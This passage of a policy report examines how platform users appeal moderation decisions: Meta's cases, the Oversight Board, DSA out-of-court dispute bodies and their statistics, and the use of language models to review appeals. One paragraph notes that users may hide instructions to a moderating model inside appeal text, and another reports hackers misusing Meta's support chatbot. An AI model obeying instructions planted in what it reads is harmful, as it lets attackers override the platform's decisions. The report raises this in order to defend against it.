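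Meta has also added automated help. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member Michael McConnell describes an AI Support Assistant that is available around the clock and helps users see why a post came down, what appeal options they have and what happens next. That is useful to people who can't find their way through the help pages, but it leaves open who decides the appeal. An assistant that can act on accounts also creates a security risk. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A hijacked account can get its owner banned, as Rodney's case shows.

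### The Oversight Board's first account case

Until 2026 the Oversight Board could review Meta's decisions about posts but not about whole accounts. On 20 January it selected its first account case, a referral from Meta, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, among other abuse. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and then disabled the account permanently.

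On 4 June, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It found the threats credible and the ban proportionate, but refused to endorse Meta's approach to bans in general. Someone without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse against the threats. The delay in enforcement also harmed the account holder, who might have changed course if Meta had acted sooner.

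Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, which leaves a large gap between the two penalties. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live anyway. Meta had imposed the live restriction on this account ten times, although the violations were in ordinary posts. Its public explanations also contradicted each other, with one page listing a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten.

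More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, mostly from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's support service, and Meta disabled the new account because banned users may not return. The comments show where the procedure fails, but they can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people who write to the Board about bans are not a random sample.

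In response, the Board set out principles for the whole industry. Users should be able to argue their case in writing, and to read the reasons for a decision and appeal it even after losing access to their account. An appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The Board accepts that AI can make reviews more accurate, but wants human reviewers to take priority in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a ban.

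Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, and it still has no mandate to take account appeals from users. On 2 December, Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a second case, which directly concerns user metadata. Meta banned an Instagram account that had a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in its name, but had posted nothing else. Meta treated the picture as a statement of the account's purpose. If the same image had appeared in an ordinary post, Meta would only have removed it.

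Meta chose both cases, and people at the company had reviewed both accounts. The user in the second case never appealed. The Board has therefore not yet examined the kind of case that produced most of the comments, in which a user believes that software banned them and then rejected their appeal.

### The Commission's case on Meta's appeals

The European Commission examined the design of the same system's forms. It opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). One finding was that users who contested a decision could not attach documents, such as proof that they owned a Facebook page.

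Article 20(4) requires a platform to reverse a decision when the complaint contains sufficient grounds. If users can only press a button to appeal, they can't give any grounds, so the platform has nothing new to consider and the appeal just repeats the original review.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will be able to write an explanation in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

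The text box and the files fix the second step of the Article 20 procedure, but the published commitments do not guarantee that anyone will read what users submit. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that the problem of wrongful bans remains unsolved. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, which says it documented more than 700 reports in Europe during 2026, wants Meta to disclose who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. A business that has lost its only sales channel may fail if the correct decision comes three months late.

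The commitments spared Meta a possible fine on these points. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that it had closed this part of the case without finding that Meta complies with all the rules involved, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has no open proceedings on Meta's moderation decisions or complaint procedures.

Users have also complained to national regulators. The complaint portal of Germany's DSA coordinator received 3,321 submissions in 2025, of which 2,033 concerned possible breaches of the DSA, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Poor explanations for account suspensions were among the main complaints.

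### Whether people see automated decisions as fair

The petition to Meta asks for human review, which suggests that users object to automation itself, but experimental results are more mixed. In a 2022 study by Ozanne and colleagues, people spent two days on a simulated social network where either other users or an AI appeared to moderate comments. Participants trusted the AI's decisions less and saw the system as less accountable, especially when the comment was ambiguous, but they did not rate the AI as less fair.

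Other researchers found no general distrust of AI moderation. Molina and Sundar reported in 2022 that 676 participants trusted AI and human moderators about equally, and that letting people give feedback to the system increased trust. Gonçalves and colleagues surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Respondents saw algorithmic moderation as more transparent than human moderation, particularly when the removal wasn't explained. Sending people to the general community guidelines made the outcome seem less fair, which is another reason to avoid stock notices.

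In 2022 Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who made it. A platform that makes fewer mistakes should therefore gain some legitimacy even if it automates more, though users who lose will still tend to find the process unfair.

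Lyons and colleagues asked people in 2022 how they would want someone to review an algorithm's decision about them. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They associated human review with dignity and with having their situation understood. Griffin and Stallman doubt that a quick look from an overworked contractor provides either. Participants wanted a reviewer who listens, which most platforms don't offer.

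Adding an appeal form may not improve how users see a moderation system. In 2020 Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several designs for appealing moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the designs made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency as well as to the decision.

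These studies mostly described "AI" or "an algorithm" to participants in a sentence or a label. They did not test a language model that reads a complaint and answers each point, which people might find more respectful than a form letter, or more insulting. Perceptions are also a poor measure of whether a procedure works. A text box could make users feel heard even if nobody reads what they write, so a platform has to test separately whether their text affects the outcome.

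### A language model as the first reader

The best argument for letting a model read appeals first is that in a few seconds, at any hour, it can go through a 500-word complaint in Portuguese, the attached files, the conversation and the rule, which a contractor with 20 seconds can't do. The complaint can also give the model facts that were missing from the first decision, such as what the student meant by "the finale". The Oversight Board's objection to repeating a decision is then weaker, because the second run has different inputs.

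A model can help decide appeals without having the power to reject any. Suppose 1,000 users appeal and 390 of them are right. The model restores a post when it has high confidence that the appeal is justified, and sends every other case to a human reviewer. If it restores 300 posts correctly and 30 by mistake, most of the wronged users get their posts back within minutes. The reviewers have 670 cases left, so they can spend about 50% more time on each.

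The 30 mistaken restorations also harm people if the posts contain threats or harassment. A platform should exclude threats against identifiable people from automatic restoration, and let the person who reported the post complain about the result. Automatic restoration may also conflict with Article 20(6), which covers every decision on a complaint, not only refusals. The platform could argue that it is only withdrawing its own mistaken penalty, which it may do at any time. That argument is untested, so staff should regularly check a sample of the restorations.

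More seriously, the second reading may repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a model has wrongly removed 1,000 posts. A second model that is right 90 percent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the first model's, would restore 900 of them. If the second model shares 600 of the first one's misreadings, perhaps because both learned little Nigerian English, it would restore only 360, which is 90 percent of the remaining 400. Using another company's model may help, but the platform has to test both models on known mistakes to find out how many they share.

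Users control the text of their appeals, so some will hide instructions to the model in it, and others will attach forged documents or have a chatbot write a moving story. A model that is swayed by fluent writing would favour people who write well or know which words work. The platform should therefore test the model on appeals that make true and false claims, with each appeal written in both plain and polished language.

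Only a person should reject an appeal against a permanent ban, and only after reading what the user wrote. The model can translate the appeal, assemble the record and point to the passages that support the user. If it also recommends an outcome, the reviewer should see the recommendation only after recording their own view.

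## Taking the dispute outside the platform

In the EU, a user who loses an internal appeal, or skips it, can ask an out-of-court dispute body to review the decision. Article 21 of the DSA gives this right to everyone who can complain to the platform under Article 20, including people who reported a post that the platform left up.

### How Article 21 works

1. A national regulator certifies the body for up to five years. The body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its reviewers the same whoever wins.
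2. The user chooses any certified body that covers the platform, the language and the type of dispute.
3. The body checks whether it can hear the case. The platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content and the same grounds has already ended in a resolution.
4. The body asks the platform for the evidence.
5. The body rules within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or 180 days if the case is highly complex. It cannot impose its ruling on either side, though both must engage with it in good faith.
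6. The platform pays the body's fees, which may not exceed the body's costs. The body may charge the user a nominal fee at most. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven certified dispute settlement bodies were operating by September 2026 and that none charged users. The bodies divide the work partly by platform. Platform Control, for example, handles complaints about Reddit, Tinder and other platforms, according to European Consumer Centre Germany's *Dispute settlement bodies for social media content*.

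Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body certified by Ireland's media regulator, publishes some of the most detailed figures. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Google Maps. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) explains that reviewers decide whether a platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions those rules make for human rights, but not whether a post is illegal. Since March 2026 they have also accepted disputes about demotion and warning screens.

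Some of the users with the worst problems may not qualify. Appeals Centre Europe does not take cases about hacked accounts, and Hungary's dispute body has rejected them because it found no separate platform decision to challenge. In May 2026, Appeals Centre Europe also listed child sexual abuse material as outside its scope. It has apparently widened that scope since then. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that 29 percent of eligible Irish disputes in the centre's latest figures concerned child exploitation and abuse.

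### When a court is the better route

Article 21 leaves users free to sue at any stage. A court is the better choice for someone who needs an order the platform must obey, compensation, or disclosure of personal data, as in *Mekić*. It is also the place to argue that a platform's terms are unlawful, since Appeals Centre Europe takes those terms as given. Many national courts can also issue an urgent temporary order sooner than Appeals Centre Europe typically decides a case. Its decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, and it has since cut that by about two weeks.

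The cost of going to court depends on the country. Under Germany's statutory fee scales, the loser of a case worth €5,000 pays roughly €2,500 to €3,000 at first instance, which covers the court and a lawyer for each side. Users can save money by representing themselves where the law allows it, as Mekić did, but a case still takes time. The free route makes more sense for one deleted joke, while a business that has lost its main sales channel may find it worth going to court as well.

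The free route can also help a user decide whether to sue. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a well-reasoned ruling shows users how strong their case is before they spend money on a lawsuit. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a certified body in Berlin.

### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions by the end of March, but reviewed the disputed content in only 2,907 of them. In the other 7,378, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

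| Type of dispute | Eligible | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Over 5,000 | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| User's own content removed | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left up | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Only the last column measures how often the reviewers found a mistake. For the two larger groups of reviewed cases, the results by platform were:

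| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% of 341 | 55% of 599 |
| Instagram | 47% of 167 | 71% of 770 |
| TikTok | 49% of 83 | 63% of 564 |
| YouTube | No figure | 53% of 227 |

As with internal appeals, these figures are not error rates, because people choose which decisions to dispute. In the right-hand column, campaign groups often made that choice. Three organisations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and Appeals Centre Europe agreed with them 68 percent of the time. If these groups searched Instagram more thoroughly than YouTube, or found clearer examples there, that could explain some of the gap between the two platforms.

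The groups' cases still suggest where moderation is weak. The Slovak organisation digiQ won 84 percent of its reviewed disputes, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. A platform could follow up by auditing a random sample of its Slovak posts.

### Winning by default

When Appeals Centre Europe asks a platform for content and doesn't receive it within 30 days, it may decide for the user. Reviewers can often judge a post that is still online by following the link, but they can't do that with a deleted post or a suspended account, so most of these default decisions involve deletions and suspensions.

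Unlike a court's default judgment, a default decision under Article 21 is not enforceable, so the account stays suspended unless the platform chooses to restore it. The user also gets no finding that the suspension was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

Combining defaults with reviewed cases produces high but uninformative win rates. When the two are combined, users won 88 percent of all decisions and about 98 percent of those on suspensions. But when reviewers examined the evidence for a suspension, they agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. Even the 35 percent overturn rate is uncertain, because platforms may have supplied files that were easiest to find or that came from cases they expected to win.

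The same problem affects other published figures. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* suggests that all 7,000 defaults concerned suspensions, but about 2,300 concerned individual posts. User Rights reports that platforms' decisions were unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded proceedings. But when it needed a platform to supply restricted content, it made 66 percent of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favored the user.

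Platforms give several reasons for not sending evidence. In suspension cases, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms reply that they cannot find it, and some send the profile text instead. In other cases, platforms argue that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing suspect content. Appeals Centre Europe disputes this. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations".

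This is probably partly true. Eder and colleagues describe platforms whose internal systems are so fragmented that staff struggle to assemble an account's enforcement history. But if a platform can't find the post that led to a ban, its own appeal reviewers can't have checked it, which raises doubts about the internal appeal as well.

YouTube objected to Appeals Centre Europe's first report, in October 2025, because the reviewers had not examined all the disputed content, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The objection is partly sound, since a default decision doesn't show that YouTube made a mistake. But YouTube didn't send Appeals Centre Europe any content to examine until after that report.

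### The figures from November 2026

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says the Centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026. It initially assessed more than 19,600 of them as eligible, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Reviewers examined the content in nearly 5,000 decisions and overturned 74 percent, up from 59 percent in the previous report. The two reporting periods overlap by six months, so the rate in the newer cases must have risen even more sharply.

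Scams account for only part of the increase. Reviewers found a violation in 86 percent of the more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up. Without those cases, the overall rate would still be about 71 percent. The overall rate doesn't show whether platforms made more mistakes, users and campaign groups brought stronger cases, or reviewers became stricter.

Appeals Centre Europe reports that Meta has made some progress in providing evidence about suspensions, but Google, which owns YouTube, supplied two of the more than 850 items requested.

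### Whether platforms follow the rulings

Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent information about what platforms do with its rulings. It reports that Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude about three months after the photographer disputed its removal, and that TikTok reversed a decision against a Romanian user. But of more than 1,000 rulings in cases from the three campaign groups, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In another 20 cases, it found that racist comments about footballers broke Instagram's rules, but several of the comments stayed up.

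User Rights tracks compliance more systematically and calculates it in two ways. The first is how often the content ended up as User Rights thought it should, which was 64.9 percent of the time overall, almost 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. This measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to file a complaint, because it measures how often complainants got what they asked for. That happened in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta.

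These figures come from a body with an interest in the system's success, but outsiders can check them. Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to publish the number of disputes taken to these bodies, the outcomes and the share of rulings the platforms implemented.

In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) argues that rulings matter even when platforms ignore them, because together they reveal repeated failures. Article 35 of the DSA also lists carrying out these rulings as one way a very large platform can reduce systemic risks. This is a reasonable argument for regulators and campaign groups, but it offers little to a person whose account is still suspended. That person can go to court or complain to the national regulator about the platform's refusal to cooperate.

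### Whether the fees reward volume

Sullivan and colleagues argue that how these bodies earn money undermines the quality of their work. They trace the idea behind Article 21 to a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. When complainants could take a dispute to an outside body, the players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions. But in the game, the outside ruling was binding, and complainants paid a substantial fee that they recovered from the platform only if they won.

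The final law changed both conditions, so rulings don't bind platforms and the user's fee is optional and nominal. Because users can choose between dispute bodies, one that charges will lose cases to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, Italy's body dropped a €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026. Platforms now pay regardless of who wins, so Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system rewards quantity. They call for empirical research before the flaw becomes fatal.

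A body that earns money from each case has an incentive to attract complaints, and it can do so by ruling for complainants. If it earns the same fee for a default as for a full review, defaults are also its most profitable work. Sullivan and colleagues identify this risk but do not measure any loss of quality. They write from experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose working group consists of platforms, which pay these fees.

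Appeals Centre Europe's results are mixed evidence for the criticism. Its overturn rate rose as its caseload grew, as critics would expect. But in the year to March 2026, it sided with platforms in 65 percent of the suspensions it reviewed. In disputes about content that platforms had left online, it sided with them in 69 percent of misinformation cases and all 19 cases about posts selling restricted goods. A regulator could test for bias by having a second body decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first ruling.

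Hungary's regulator, however, justified abolishing its fee as removing a barrier for users. Even €10 would discourage some people from disputing the removal of a joke, however good their case. Eder and colleagues add that a platform can reduce the fees it pays by making better decisions. But it can also reduce them by not telling users that dispute bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms have made no progress on properly informing users, which Article 17 requires.

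A small refundable fee might discourage careless complaints, but it would do nothing about the missing evidence. Paying bodies less for a default decision than for a full review would address the incentive more directly. However, platforms would then save money by withholding files unless regulators penalised them for it.

### The case file an outside reviewer needs

Appeals Centre Europe reports its results by platform, policy and type of dispute, so its overturn rates combine decisions by language models, older software and people. Its reviewers usually don't need to know which of these made a decision, because they can read the post and the rule and decide whether the platform got it right.

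They need more when a case is borderline or the user suspects that something other than the post affected the verdict. The table shows a file that would let a reviewer investigate, with invented entries for the student's case.

| Item | Entry in the student's file | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Post and conversation | The reply about the ending and the post it answers | Whether it reads as a joke |
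| Rule | The public rule and the text in the prompt, both as of 3 November 2026 | Whether the model applied the rule that users could read |
| User data supplied | Location: Lagos. Past violations: one, for spam | Whether irrelevant facts reached the model |
| Surrounding code | One user report, classifier score 0.91, no exemptions | Why the platform examined this reply |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Whether anyone can run the case again |
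| Original output | "Remove", with the complete rationale | Whether the notice gave the same reason |
| Human steps | None before removal. On appeal, one reviewer spent 40 seconds and saw the model's verdict first | Whether anyone considered the user's argument |

In this example, the reviewer could overturn the removal based on the first two rows. The other rows would show that the platform had given the model a location it didn't need and that the appeal was a formality. The platform should fix both problems for everyone.

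The file for a suspension should contain the same record for every violation that counted toward it. If three violations led to the suspension, the last post can't show whether the first two findings were correct. Appeals Centre Europe's usual request would therefore fail to detect a suspension based on one real violation and two misread jokes.

The same standard should apply to the dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe says an expert team makes its rulings, and it more than doubled that team in 2026. If a dispute body uses a language model to draft or decide rulings, it should disclose this and test whether its model makes the same errors as the platforms. Otherwise the student could lose three times because of the same mistake about Nigerian English.

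### Privacy, security and models that change

A complete file contains information about other people, such as the person who received the reply and the person who reported it. The platform can remove the reporter's name, which rarely affects whether a post broke a rule. It can also limit the file to data that the model or the surrounding code used. A platform that finds the resulting file too intrusive to share should ask why it gave the model so much data.

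Text records of decisions take little storage. If each record is 5 kilobytes, a platform making a million decisions a day would accumulate about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Video takes far more space, but the platform can delete records once the time for disputes has passed. Users have at least six months to complain internally, Appeals Centre Europe accepts cases about removals and suspensions up to six months old, and a ruling normally takes up to 90 days, so keeping records for about a year would cover most disputes.

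Keeping the prompts secure is harder. X withholds its spam prompts because it fears people would exploit them, and sending copies to eleven dispute bodies would make a leak more likely. A platform could instead let reviewers read the prompt on its own system under a duty of confidentiality. The user should still receive the post, the rule, their own data and the reason for the verdict. If the ruling depends on a detail that only the reviewer has read, the user cannot respond to it, so the reviewer should at least describe that detail in general terms.

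By the time a case reaches a dispute body, it may be impossible to rerun it on the original model. A platform that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the old version available, whereas one that uses a model with downloadable weights can store a copy. Even the original model may give a different answer the second time. Running the case on a newer model shows only what the platform would decide today, which may be a good reason to restore a post but can't establish why the platform removed it.

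Storing the model's inputs and output therefore matters more than being able to repeat the decision. A reviewer can use these records to compare the notice with the model's original answer and identify the data the model received, even if the model is no longer available. If the platform has kept neither, a person should decide the case afresh from the post and the rule. If the platform no longer has the post either, it should lift the penalty.
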